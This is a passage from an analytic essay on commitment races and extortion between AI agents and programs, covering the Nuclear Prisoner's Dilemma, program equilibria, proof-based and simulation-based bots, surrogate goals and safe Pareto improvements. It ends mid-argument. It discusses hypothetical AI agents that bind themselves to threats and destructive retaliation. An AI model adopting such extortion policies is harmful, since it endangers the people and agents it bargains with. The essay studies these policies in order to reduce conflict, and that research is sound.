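The same symmetry arises with the Nuke rule. The target reasons that if it adapts to the threatener's policy, threateners will choose policies that exploit this, so it refuses no matter what it learns about the threatener. The threatener reasons that if it adapts to the target's policy, targets will exploit this by refusing, so it keeps the rule no matter what it learns about the target. Anyone who accepts the target's argument has to explain what is wrong with the threatener's. If both act on their arguments, each gets −100.

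One objection is that intelligent agents would never make such stupid commitments. Kokotajlo answered that they would be under pressure to commit before they were wise enough to see the danger. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and luckily she couldn't bind herself to do it. He also considered the objection that ruinous fights are fairly rare among people. But people can't bind themselves by editing their own code, as an AI might. He believed the stakes were high enough to deserve more thought, though he didn't think disaster was the likely outcome.

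### Would sensible agents race?

Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to a commitment. His randomised response to unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game is the same whichever player committed first, so someone who knows this gains nothing by racing to commit early.

Kokotajlo agreed that a rational agent would probably handle such situations well, but he worried about agents that aren't rational in this sense. Experts asked today for a theory of rationality will offer CDT, EDT or the game theorist's advice to respond optimally to your opponent. An agent that follows any of these is what he calls a consequentialist. An AI might adopt one of these theories early in its development and be caught in a race before it could switch to a better one.

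Wei Dai was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009, but he and others seemed to have got stuck at about the same place. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one particular game, but Dai didn't know how to turn that into a decision theory, even an informal one. He thought it plausible that agents can do no better than race as cleverly as possible, perhaps with some trading mixed in. Yudkowsky agreed that he didn't know how to solve the underlying problem.

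Kokotajlo then suggested looking beyond simple decision theories. Evolution has given people defences against exploitation, and many cultures have developed ideas of fairness that let people with different interests get along without rewarding bullies. An AI could learn from this history. It could also have a built-in test for exploitation and refuse to do anything that fails it. The more agents have such defences, the more often bullies end up in fights, and the less reason anyone has to commit to bullying. He was fairly optimistic for these reasons, but still considered the problem unsolved and one of the most important to work on.

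Dai doubted that people were good models, because governments often negotiate with terrorists and many people give in even to bluffs. Kokotajlo pointed out that most people would pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. Dai replied that today's exploiters have to keep their victims alive and reasonably content, but future ones might not need to.

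DiGiovanni raised a more basic objection. A built-in refusal to give in discourages only those who adapt to it. Potential exploiters, like their targets, may worry that compromising will lose them bargaining power, and so build in a refusal to be fair. Kokotajlo answered that nobody can exploit an agent that never gives in, although they can still harm it. DiGiovanni accepted this, but added that a threatener that does such harm for no benefit isn't necessarily stupid. It may have made a commitment that looked profitable in advance and then met a target that wouldn't give in. A refuser that meets an accidental threatener is in the same position.

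*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* makes the general argument about what it calls the Fair Policy, which is to make a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. This policy solves the problem if practically everyone adopts it, or if others choose their policies in response to yours. But you didn't choose yours in response to theirs, because you didn't want them to exploit you, so you can't be confident that they will choose theirs in response to yours.

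You also can't rely on everyone reaching the same conclusion independently. Two agents may nominally follow the same decision theory but model the situation differently, or they may have learned to bargain against different opponents. If two updateless agents both refuse to let their demands depend on each other's, they are playing Chicken with simultaneous moves. Each will drive straight on if it is confident enough that the other will swerve, and nothing guarantees that their expectations are compatible. DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict most of the time, but he doesn't think these arguments show that they will.

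### Why priors matter

Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) traces the difficulty to a trade-off between learning and bargaining power. Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents have no reason to fear information, because they will use it only as their past selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the agent must still decide which of its future actions should depend on what it learns. Letting its actions depend on more information will help it respond well in some situations and allow other agents to exploit it in different ones. Any rule for choosing relies on beliefs about which other agents it will face, so agents with different priors may adopt policies that clash.

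Greater intelligence may not help bargainers reach agreement. As Soto pointed out, an agent that gets smarter will find it easier to beat a human at Go, but not to beat a copy of itself. If bargainers get better at tricking each other as fast as they get better at cooperating, agreement may never become easy.

In the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents can each choose the policy with the higher average payoff and still destroy each other. A threatener that can't look at individual targets does best to install the Nuke rule if it expects more than 95.7% of them to give in. A target choosing between always refusing and always giving in should refuse if it expects less than 7.27% of the parties that would extort it to be unresponsive. Suppose the threatener correctly believes that 97% of targets give in, and the target correctly believes that 3% of threateners are unresponsive. The threatener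 averages 11.55 with the rule and 10 without it, and the target averages 6.7 by refusing and 2 by giving in. But if a threatener with the rule meets a target that refuses, each gets −100.

The threatener could reduce its own risk by pressing Nuke only some of the time after a refusal and defecting otherwise. The table gives an original calculation of how this changes the beliefs each side needs.

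| Chance of Nuke after a refusal | Average for both after a refusal | Threatener should commit if it expects surrender more often than | Target should always refuse if the unresponsive share is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −100 | 95.7% | 7.27% |
| 50% | −47.5 | 92.0% | 13.9% |
| 10% | −5.5 | 75.6% | 51.6% |
| 3% | 1.85 | 62.0% | 98.2% |

Even a 3% chance of an explosion is enough to make a CDT target that moves first give in, because it lowers the value of refusing from 2 to 1.85. The threatener also needs much less confidence to make the threat. But the target now loses almost nothing by refusing, so it can safely adopt a policy of refusal even if nearly all threateners are unresponsive. An explosion is equally bad for both sides, so if the threatener makes its commitment less dangerous to itself, it also makes refusal less dangerous to the target.

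### The rock that asks for $9

Christopher King (2024) argued in *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* that no way of responding to commitments can work against every opponent, though some people have hoped for one. In his version of the Ultimatum Game, two players each name a whole number of dollars, and each gets the amount it named if the total is no more than $10. A rock with "$9" written on it always names $9. If an LDT agent responds by naming $1, the rock gets $9, which is more than an LDT agent would get in the rock's place.

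If the agent refuses the rock's demand, it gets nothing, and an agent that settles for $1 does better. So however an agent responds to such rocks, a different agent would do better in some situation. King concluded that if rationality means winning, no agent is rational in every situation.

One commenter replied that the game is unfair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, because the payoff depends on what kind of thing the player is, not just on what it does. King answered that if games against LDT agents don't count as fair, calling LDT the best theory for fair problems is like calling a hare the best racer in a race for tortoises. Another commenter said that being more rational in one case doesn't make an agent more rational overall, or else it would be rational to buy whichever lottery ticket turned out to win.

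Rocks get nothing when they meet each other. Suppose that LDT agents get $5 each when they meet and always name $1 to a rock. Rocks then do better on average than LDT agents as long as they make up less than 80% of the population. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the agents instead name $1 to a rock slightly less than five times out of nine, so rocks average slightly less than $5 against them. LDT agents then do better than rocks however many rocks there are. When the rocks are natural, these agents do worse than agents that always name $1, but they don't give anybody a reason to make more rocks.

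King's argument therefore shows that you can't choose among policies without some idea of which opponents you will meet and how they came about, but not that all policies are equally good.

### What could break the symmetry?

A Prudent Extorter extorts only targets that give in, while a Naive Extorter threatens everybody. Both get 15 from an easy victim. Against a refuser that is willing to cooperate, the Prudent Extorter gets 10 and the Naive Extorter gets −100. Two Prudent Extorters cooperate and get 10 each, while two Naive Extorters blow each other up. In a single encounter, the Prudent Extorter never does worse by sparing refusers. Naive extortion can be the better policy only if it frightens others into giving in.

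When a Naive Extorter meets a Prudent Extorter, the Prudent Extorter refuses and both explode. The Prudent Extorter could save itself by giving in to agents that threaten everyone, but other Prudent Extorters could see this in its code and would have a reason to become naive. Its prudence only covers whom to threaten, so when it is threatened it faces the same decision as any other target. Still, a Naive Extorter in a population of Prudent Extorters gets −100 from everyone it meets, whereas refusers who are willing to cooperate get along well with each other. DiGiovanni similarly thinks that fair demands are safer than aggressive ones because a wider range of agents will accept them, though an agent with unusual values may not care much about safety.

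Targets can also help each other. Once more than one target in 23 refuses, a threatener that treats them all alike no longer gains from the Nuke rule, and an outsider may be able to deter it before that many refuse. In Armstrong's story, the Countess's brother could tell the Baron that he will shoot him if he blackmails her. For this to work, the brother needs the same advantage over the Baron that the Baron has over the Countess. Kokotajlo thinks everyone might gang up in advance on agents with a reputation for bullying, much as governments do with kidnappers. However, each target would rather let the others do the resisting.

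A commenter on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, gave a different kind of answer, arguing that refusing an unfair offer from a rock punishes the earlier decision to become a rock rather than the rock itself. If most rocks used to be unfair bargainers who hid their history, other players will come to suspect all rocks and refuse them, so becoming a rock will no longer be profitable.

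This works only if the decision to become a rock depended on how others were likely to respond. The post's author noticed that this left a gap in the argument. A target could make an exception for agents that turned themselves into rocks before realising the target would do this. That seems safe, because the exception can't have encouraged them. But an agent could then win by binding itself without thinking about the target, so the race may start again. The author came to think that refusal might influence even these agents, if the target's reasoning consists of simple steps that a much simpler mind could anticipate. In the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, a threatener that has never looked at this target must still have some expectation of what targets do, or it would have no reason to install the rule. A line of reasoning shared by many targets can affect that expectation, though one unusual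 refuser can't.

### Delays and milder penalties

The same post originally argued that an agent can think for as long as it likes about what to demand, provided that it doesn't look at the other side's commitment before making its own. If both sides then demand a little too much, they can limit the damage with mild penalties. In the post's example, each side demands 51% of a pie and has committed to destroying some of the other's share if its own demand isn't met. Both end up with 47%. By the same formula, each would get 20% if both demanded 60%, and nothing if both demanded two thirds.

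The author later gave up the claim that an agent can easily avoid thinking about the other side, but still thought such penalties could keep a small disagreement from becoming a disaster. A Nuke button is less suitable because a nuclear explosion can't be small, though the threatener could press the button with a small probability.

Another LessWrong user proposed making every commitment provisional for a fixed time, such as a minute. A trusted system records when each party announced its commitment. Before the time is up, both parties privately decide whether to keep their commitments, and the later party can make its decision depend on the earlier party's. If two drivers in Chicken throw out their steering wheels a second apart, the later driver can choose to swerve unless the earlier one backs down. The proposer thought the hardest part would be getting everyone to use the system, since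 parties could still bind themselves in other ways.

This system would prevent many explosions, but it doesn't stop extortion. A threatener that registers the Nuke rule before the target registers a policy of refusal still gets 15, because the target is now supposed to back down. Targets would need to register their refusals early, ideally before any threatener had heard of them. The system also can't help with an accidental threatener that has never used it.

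Kokotajlo suggested a different kind of delay, in which an agent could avoid thinking in detail about what hostile agents might commit to until it has found a good way to bargain. DiGiovanni would also leave the choice of bargaining strategy to more capable future agents, as long as safe Pareto improvements or similar safeguards are in place first.

But some agents may prefer to keep the risk of conflict high. DiGiovanni imagines two AIs, Friendly and Clippy, that could agree on a procedure for making small concessions until their demands are compatible. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down without the procedure. It also expects Friendly to demand more once there is no risk of a costly conflict, so it declines to take part. Friendly could promise not to demand more than it would have otherwise, but then it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had refused to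 take part.

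## What does the theory of programs that read each other settle?

In a commitment race, each side tries to bind itself before it learns what the other has done. Game theorists have also studied a setting where neither side can go first, because both players submit computer programs at the same time. The programs read each other's code, and each then makes a move for its owner. The Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma began as a story about programs like these, so one might hope to learn from the theory whether a target should refuse.

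### Program games

Take an ordinary game for two players with payoff functions u₁ and u₂. In the corresponding program game, player 1 submits a program p₁ and player 2 submits p₂. Player 1's move is p₁(p₂), the output of p₁ when it reads the code of p₂, and player 2's move is p₂(p₁). Player i's payoff is

Uᵢ(p₁, p₂) = uᵢ(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)).

A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different program while the other player's program stayed the same.

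In 2004 Tennenholtz, in *Program Equilibrium*, worked out which payoffs such equilibria can produce. His answer depends on the lowest payoff to which your opponent can hold you when you respond as well as possible:

v₁ = the minimum, over player 2's strategies, of the best payoff player 1 can get in reply.

He proved that the players can get any payoffs in equilibrium that they could reach by choosing their moves independently, possibly at random, as long as each player i gets at least vᵢ. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems. The proof has both players submit the same program:

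```
if the other program is identical to this one:
    play my part of the agreed outcome
else:
    play the move that holds the other player down to v
```

A player who submits any other program gets at most v, so nobody gains by deviating. Conversely, no equilibrium gives a player less than v, because that player could switch to a program that guarantees v.

Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist who has written several papers on the subject, said on episode 49 of the podcast AXRP that in some sense "almost everything can happen" (Filan, 2026).

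### What the Nuke button adds

In the running game without the Nuke button, you can guarantee yourself 5 by defecting, and an opponent who defects can hold you to 5, so v is 5 for both players. The extortion outcome gives the target only 2, so by the theorem no program equilibrium produces it. Milder exploitation is still possible. If the target always cooperates and the other player cooperates three eighths of the time, the target averages exactly 5 and the other player averages 13.1.

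With the button, each player can force the other's payoff down to −100, the lowest in the game, so every outcome becomes an equilibrium outcome.

| Outcome | Target gets | Threatener gets | Equilibrium without Nuke | Equilibrium with Nuke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 10 | 10 | yes | yes |
| Target gives in | 2 | 15 | no | yes |
| Threatener gives in | 15 | 2 | no | yes |
| Both defect | 5 | 5 | yes | yes |
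| Explosion | −100 | −100 | not available | yes |

Extortion can be an equilibrium even without Tennenholtz's matching programs. If the target submits a program that always cooperates and the threatener submits the Nuke rule, neither player can gain by switching programs. Any program that refused would get the target −100 instead of 2, and the threatener is already getting 15, the most that anyone can get. Mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium, for example if both players submit programs that cooperate with anyone who cooperates with them and otherwise defect. Because both outcomes are equilibria, the equilibrium condition alone doesn't establish that the target should refuse.

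The cooperative equilibrium doesn't settle how to respond to a Nuke rule either. The target's program might always refuse, or it might give in 95% of the time. In both cases the other player does best to submit a cooperative program, and both players get 10. Nobody submits a Nuke rule in this equilibrium, so the target's response to one never affects its payoff, and equilibrium hardly limits what that response can be. The response would affect the target's payoff only if it met an accidental threatener.

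### Programs that compare source code

Tennenholtz's program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Critch (2016) pointed out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one copy makes the two programs defect against each other. Oesterheld gave Filan another example, in which one programmer writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The programmers mean the same thing, but their programs defect against each other.

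*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of these programs to an all-out war between cliques. With Nuke as the penalty, the comparison would be literally true. Players who only want mutual cooperation can use Defect as the penalty, so that each loses 5 rather than 110 over a stray comment. An extortionist can't be this lenient, because a target that expects mutual defection as the penalty would rather refuse and get 5.

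A program that nobody chose strategically will almost never exactly match the code a target checks for. A target that compares source code therefore refuses an accidental threatener, but only because the threatener's code is unfamiliar, and it would treat a harmless program with unfamiliar code the same way.

### Programs that search for proofs

A more flexible program, which Barasz and colleagues call FairBot, looks for a mathematical proof about what its opponent will do:

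```
if I can prove that the other program cooperates with me:
    Cooperate
else:
    Defect
```

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen try to predict this result, including himself, were wrong at first. The cooperation follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. You can see from their code that if P is provable, they will find the proof and cooperate, which makes P true. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable, so they find a proof and cooperate. A real program has to stop searching at some point, but Critch showed that the argument still works if both programs search through long enough proofs.

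FairBots written in different languages can still cooperate. FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which Barasz and colleagues considered wasteful, since it could have scored 15 instead of 10 by defecting. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore cooperates with FairBot but defects against the program that always cooperates.

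FairBot and PrudentBot both refuse to give in to the Nuke rule. A threatener with the rule never cooperates, so neither program can prove that it will, and both defect and get −100. Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. This is clearly desirable in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. With a Nuke button, it means always refusing, which is worse than always giving in once the share of accidental threateners exceeds the 7.27% threshold.

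Löb's theorem can also produce disasters. Oesterheld pointed out to Filan that nothing in the argument depends on cooperation being good. Whichever move two such programs look for a proof of, they will both end up making. Consider a program that somebody might write purely for defence:

```
if I can prove that the other program presses Nuke:
    press Nuke
else:
    Cooperate
```

Two copies of this program will blow each other up if their searches are long enough, by the same reasoning that leads two FairBots to cooperate. This happens even though neither program makes a demand and neither programmer wanted an explosion.

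### Odd variants

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) specifies a concrete formal system for these proofs and checks the results in Lean, a proof-checking language. It confirms that FairBot cooperates with itself and with a constant cooperator if the search limit is large enough, and that it defects against a constant defector at any limit.

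They also settled an open question about how FairBot plays against its mirror image, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof in their system gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves against each other. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot must defect and its mirror image must cooperate. With the payoffs used here, FairBot would get 15 and its mirror image 2.

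Another result shows how hard it can be to tell what a conditional rule will do. Critch and two co-authors described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you will defect". They thought it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough search limit, it defects against every opponent. A proof that the program defects would also prove the conditional, because a conditional with a false first half is true. Such a proof would therefore make the program defect, so its defection is self-fulfilling whatever its opponent does. Someone could write a program like this as a precaution and accidentally produce one that always defects.

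A harmless variant can also make cooperation uncertain. One program in the paper cooperates with everyone except a single opponent, which it tries to identify by its code. It cooperates with FairBot only because it searches for a proof that FairBot is that opponent and finds none. FairBot will cooperate in return only if it can prove, within its own limit on proof length, that this search fails. Whether a short enough proof exists depends on an open problem about the length of proofs, so nobody knows whether FairBot would cooperate with this program or exploit it.

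Evolved or trained programs may contain many irrelevant checks of this kind. Even without them, a target that relies on proofs may be unable to prove anything useful about a large neural network.

### Programs that simulate each other

The obvious alternative to proving what your opponent will do is to run its program and copy the result. But if both programs do this, they run each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this by giving the program a small probability ε of stopping:

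```
with probability ε:
    Cooperate
otherwise:
    run the other program against me and copy its move
```

When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that simply cooperates, and all the others copy it. If ε is 1%, this takes about 100 steps on average. Oesterheld compared the program to tit-for-tat, which also starts by cooperating.

Programs built on different approaches to robust cooperation can cooperate with each other. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Oesterheld (2022) proved that the simulating program cooperates with FairBot and with a version of PrudentBot that tolerates opponents that occasionally cooperate with a program that always defects. The program that compares source code cooperates with none of these.

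Now suppose the simulating program meets the Nuke rule, and the threatener checks what the target will do by running the target's program. The threatener never cooperates, so the target cooperates only with probability ε, and there is almost always an explosion. Telling the target to cooperate whenever its simulation returns Nuke only partly prevents this. If the simulated threatener's check shows the target cooperating, the simulation returns Defect, and the target copies it and defects. If the check shows the target defecting, the simulation returns Nuke, and the target cooperates. The target therefore cooperates only about half the time, and the threatener presses Nuke about half the time.

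In the simulation, the target sees a move but not the condition attached to it, so an extortionist can look like an ordinary defector. The target can learn more by running the other program against two "rocks", one that always cooperates and one that always defects. A program that returns Defect against the first and Nuke against the second has the Nuke rule and applies it even to rocks. A Prudent Extorter, which doesn't apply the rule to rocks, would return Defect both times and still look like an ordinary defector.

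The table shows what a target would get with each program. The source-comparing program uses Defect as its penalty, and ε is very small.

| Target's program | Against a slightly reworded copy | Against a constant cooperator | Against the Nuke rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares source code | 5 | 15 | −100 |
| FairBot | 10 | 10 | −100 |
| PrudentBot | 10 | 15 | −100 |
| Simulates and copies | 10 | 10 | nearly always −100 |

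All four programs refuse the Nuke rule because they were designed for a game in which a program loses little by refusing a defector. The theory would also permit adding a line to any of them that makes it give in.

### Which outcomes can simulation sustain?

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines whether programs that simulate each other can reach all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem. Oesterheld's original program can look at only one previous move, and it usually can't simulate two opponents at once, because the simulations multiply faster than they stop. The paper's newer programs use a list of random numbers to decide when to stop, and pass the rest of the list to the programs they simulate. All the simulations then stop at the same depth, so a program can examine a whole imagined history of play.

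If the players share one list, these programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that are strictly better for each player than v. In the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, that includes the extortion outcome.

If each player has a private list, the programs can't sustain every outcome. Suppose you break an agreement a small fraction q of the time. Your opponent's simulations detect this about as often, but not on the same occasions, so the penalty usually falls when you are keeping the agreement. You therefore gain about q times the temptation and lose about q times the penalty. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, one player can keep $3 or send it to a second player, who receives double, $6. The second player should return $4 but would gain $4 by keeping it. The worst penalty the first player can impose is to send nothing, which costs the second player only $2, so the newer programs can't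 sustain the fair outcome.

This test doesn't rule out extortion in the running game. Under mutual cooperation, a player gains 5 by defecting and loses 8 if the other player defects in response, so cooperation survives by a margin of 3. Under extortion, the target gains 3 by defecting and loses 102 if the threatener presses Nuke, so extortion survives by a margin of 99. (Both also survive if the player deviates more often.)

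The players can also get the fair outcome in the $3 example if the second player submits a program that always returns the $4. The first player's program simulates it twice and sends the money only if it was fair both times. The second player therefore has a strategic reason to submit a constant program, so a target can't assume that a program is an accident just because it ignores its opponent.

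Cooper and colleagues consider it an advantage that their programs treat any two programs alike if they behave the same way. This makes cooperation robust to changes in wording. It also means that a target that simulates the other program must treat a strategic Nuke rule and an accidental one alike if they behave identically.

### Knowing only part of the program

So far, both programs could read each other completely. Duclaux and colleagues also modelled partial transparency, where a program receives a set of probabilities for which program its opponent might be, instead of the opponent's code. These probabilities depend on the program the opponent submitted, but two different programs may produce the same probabilities and so look identical.

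A player has undetectable deviations if it can always switch to a program that looks the same to its opponent but makes any move it likes. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, in any equilibrium without randomisation, such a player must play a best reply to its opponent's move. If both players have undetectable deviations, reading each other's programs adds no equilibrium outcomes to those of the ordinary game.

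In the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, it therefore matters who can read whom:

| Who can read the other's program | Can both cooperate? | Can the target be giving in? |
|---|---|---|
| Both | yes | yes |
| Only the threatener | no | yes |
| Only the target | no | no |
| Neither | no | no |

If the target can't read the threatener's program, cooperation breaks down because the threatener could secretly defect and get 15 instead of 10. Extortion still works because defecting is already a best reply to a cooperating target. If the threatener can't read the target's program, the target could secretly defect and get 5 instead of 2, so extortion breaks down, but so does cooperation. A target that hides its code is safer from threats but loses the chance to get 10.

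Duclaux and colleagues also ran experiments with eight programs playing an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program cooperated if it assigned a high enough probability to facing an opponent it would choose to cooperate with. When the required probability was 80%, there was no fully cooperative equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.48 there was one, and every simulated population reached it as the more successful programs spread. When programs required certainty, there was a fully cooperative equilibrium only at full transparency.

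None of the eight programs had a Nuke button. If they had one, transparency could help extortionists as well as cooperators. Even full transparency wouldn't let the target determine whether an extortion policy was deliberate or accidental, because it reveals only which program the opponent submitted, not why.

### Opponents that nobody chose

In a program equilibrium, each program is a best reply to the other. A strategic Nuke rule can meet this condition, but nobody selected an accidental rule as a reply to anything. The theory also tends to assume that programs stop running and produce a move, which an accidental program may not do.

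Filan asked Oesterheld about a friendlier version of this problem, whether a program should cooperate with one that always cooperates. Oesterheld thinks you don't really want to cooperate if most of your opponents are inanimate objects and you happen to meet a rock with "cooperate" written on it. But if Oesterheld had written the program himself, you should suspect that he might have picked it at random from a hierarchy. The first program in the hierarchy always cooperates, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, and so on. If you exploited the first program, you would lose the cooperation of the second.

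Filan suggested that a program check whether somebody designed its opponent strategically, then act like FairBot if so and defect otherwise. He worried that programs would do this check in different ways, and that it would make them harder to prove things about. Oesterheld imagined a tournament in which your program learns who wrote its opponent. He thought it should be careful if that person had published on program equilibrium, but assume the opponent was probably a mistake if that person was a beginner. He guessed that about 30% of the programs in such tournaments fundamentally don't work.

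Knowing the author would also help against the Nuke rule. A target that knows nobody chose its opponent strategically can exploit a constant cooperator but should give in to a Nuke rule. Without that knowledge, the target has to rely on its beliefs about where such programs come from. Oesterheld said much the same about a water bottle, that you just have to form beliefs about what it could have been. Filan replied that somebody did design the bottle with its users' behaviour in mind.

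Suppose we add accidents to the theory, so that 5% of counterparties are accidental threateners and the other 95% choose their programs. (The calculation is original.) If those 95% all submit FairBots, a target that cooperates with them and gives in to every Nuke rule averages 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 = 9.6. Giving in just under 22/23 of the time would get it only 9.4, so its best reply is to give in every time. But the players who submitted FairBots would then do better by switching to the Nuke rule, which would get them 15 instead of 10. Once they switch, the target gets only 2.

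The earlier calculations favoured occasional refusal because in them the target fixes its policy first. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, and Oesterheld describes it as one-sided transparency. In a program game, both players choose at the same time. The case for randomising depends on the target choosing first, or on its using a theory such as FDT to reason as if it did.

Occasional refusal can still be part of an equilibrium if other programs reward it. PrudentBot already checks how its opponent treats a constant defector. Suppose the 95% instead submit programs that cooperate with a target only if it cooperates with them and would give in to the Nuke rule less than 22/23 of the time. They would defect against a target that always gave in, which would then average 4.85. A target that refuses just often enough gets 9.4, and nobody gains by switching to the Nuke rule. The players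 who submit these programs get 10, the same as they would get from that target without checking, so they have no reason in equilibrium to include the check.

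## Can the damage be limited without knowing the origin?

A target that can't tell how a Nuke rule arose can still try to make refusal less disastrous. The threshold for always refusing is only 7.27% because an explosion leaves the target with −100. If the harm left it with 0 instead, regardless of who the threatener was, the threshold would be (10 − 2)/(10 − 0), or 80%, and the target would seldom need to know the rule's origin.

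Several proposals try to reduce the harm by changing only what happens when neither side concedes. They leave open who should concede.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that others' threats will target that goal instead of something that matters. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year.

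*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has an AI agent that makes such decisions for him. He tells it to mind Alice burning $100 of her own money just as much as it would mind the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, and she is as likely to get her way as before. If the agent refuses and she carries out that threat, Bob loses nothing.

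We could add a button called Burn to the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma. Like Nuke, it leaves the threatener with −100, but it leaves the target with 0. Suppose the target gives in to either threat 95% of the time. A threatener averages 9.25 with either threat, less than the 10 it would get without extortion, so responsive threateners still don't extort the target. Against an unresponsive threatener, the target averages −3.1 if the threat is Nuke and 1.9 if it is Burn.

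The threatener has no reason yet to prefer Burn to Nuke. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* suggests making the substitute slightly less bad for the threatener to carry out. If carrying out Burn left the threatener with −99, it would average 9.30 by threatening Burn and 9.25 by threatening Nuke. But the target must not become less willing to give in to Burn just because Burn is harmless. If it gave in to Burn only half the time, any threatener that understood this would go back to Nuke.

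The threatener also has to believe that the target will respond to both threats alike. A threatener that believes this loses nothing by switching, but it does lose something if the target commits to never giving in. Oesterheld and colleagues see another advantage in that nobody has to work out how strong each side's bargaining position is. To buy the threatener off with a fixed payment, by contrast, the target would first have to estimate what the threat was worth.

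### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) looked for Pareto improvements that people could agree on without predicting how a conflict would go. They imagined players who send representatives to play a game for them and can't put probabilities on what the representatives will do.

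DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, define the idea for programs that read each other. Let p be the pair of programs that the players would otherwise have submitted, and let f be a change to both programs. Then f is a safe Pareto improvement if

U(f(p)) ≥ U(p) for both players, whatever p is,

and at least one player does strictly better for some p.

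Suppose both sides in the running game agree to disconnect the Nuke button. Their programs bargain exactly as before, but if the result is "Nuke", both players get 0. Imagine 1,000 encounters with threateners that have the Nuke rule, in which the target gives in 950 times and refuses 50 times. The agreement raises the target's average from −3.1 to 1.9 and the threateners' from 9.25 to 14.25. If the target had always given in, the agreement would have changed nothing. Provided that the bargaining really does stay the same, both sides can see that the agreement won't leave them worse off, even if they don't know how often the target will refuse.

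The bargaining will change if the programs treat a disconnected button as harmless. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, therefore have the players bargain through a "token game", in which the moves are only words until the players commit to acting on the result. They argue that if the token game has the same strategic structure as the original, players should expect both games to end the same way. In the running example, the programs would have to bargain as if Nuke still meant −100.

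Similarly, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could hold a lottery instead, with each country's chance of getting the territory equal to its chance of winning the war. They would avoid the fighting without agreeing on whose territory it should be, though they would have to agree on the odds.

### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé's programs arrange such a substitute themselves. Each contains an ordinary program, called its default, and a proposal for replacing bad outcomes:

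```
if the other program cannot renegotiate:
    play my default program
else:
    work out what our two defaults would do to each other
    if we both propose the same improvement on that outcome:
        play my part of the improvement
    else:
        play my part of the original outcome
```

If a refuser and a threatener with the Nuke rule both use programs of this kind, the programs first compute that the players' defaults would cause an explosion. If both programs then propose walking away with 0, the players do that. If one proposes 0 each and the other proposes mutual defection, which gives 5 each, the threatener presses Nuke. So the players could fight over which improvement to adopt.

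To make agreement easier, the paper's more elaborate programs each list a set of acceptable improvements. If the lists overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap that no other outcome there improves on for both players. Each list can also depend on the other program's list, so a player can include a modest fallback against only some opponents. If it included the fallback against everyone, it might get the fallback from an opponent that would have accepted something better for that player.

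DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that players will at least be willing to fall back on the Pareto meet minimum, which gives each player the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. In the running game, the target's worst efficient outcome is giving in, which gets it 2. The threatener's worst is cooperating while the target defects, which also gets it 2, so the Pareto meet minimum is 2 each. The players could reach it by both defecting and then each destroying 3 of their 5 points.

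The players destroy points they could keep because each wants a fallback that doesn't reward the other for holding out. After a clash, the target adds to its list only outcomes that give the threatener exactly 2 and itself at least 2. The threatener likewise adds only outcomes that give the target exactly 2. The two additions overlap only at 2 each, which is what either player would have got by conceding completely. Players may agree on something better, but the paper shows they won't always have a reason to.

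If both players use such programs, each is certain to get at least 2. The harder question is whether each would choose one on its own. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, any player can add the fallback to its program without expecting to do worse. The players' beliefs about each other don't have to be accurate, but each must be certain of two things:

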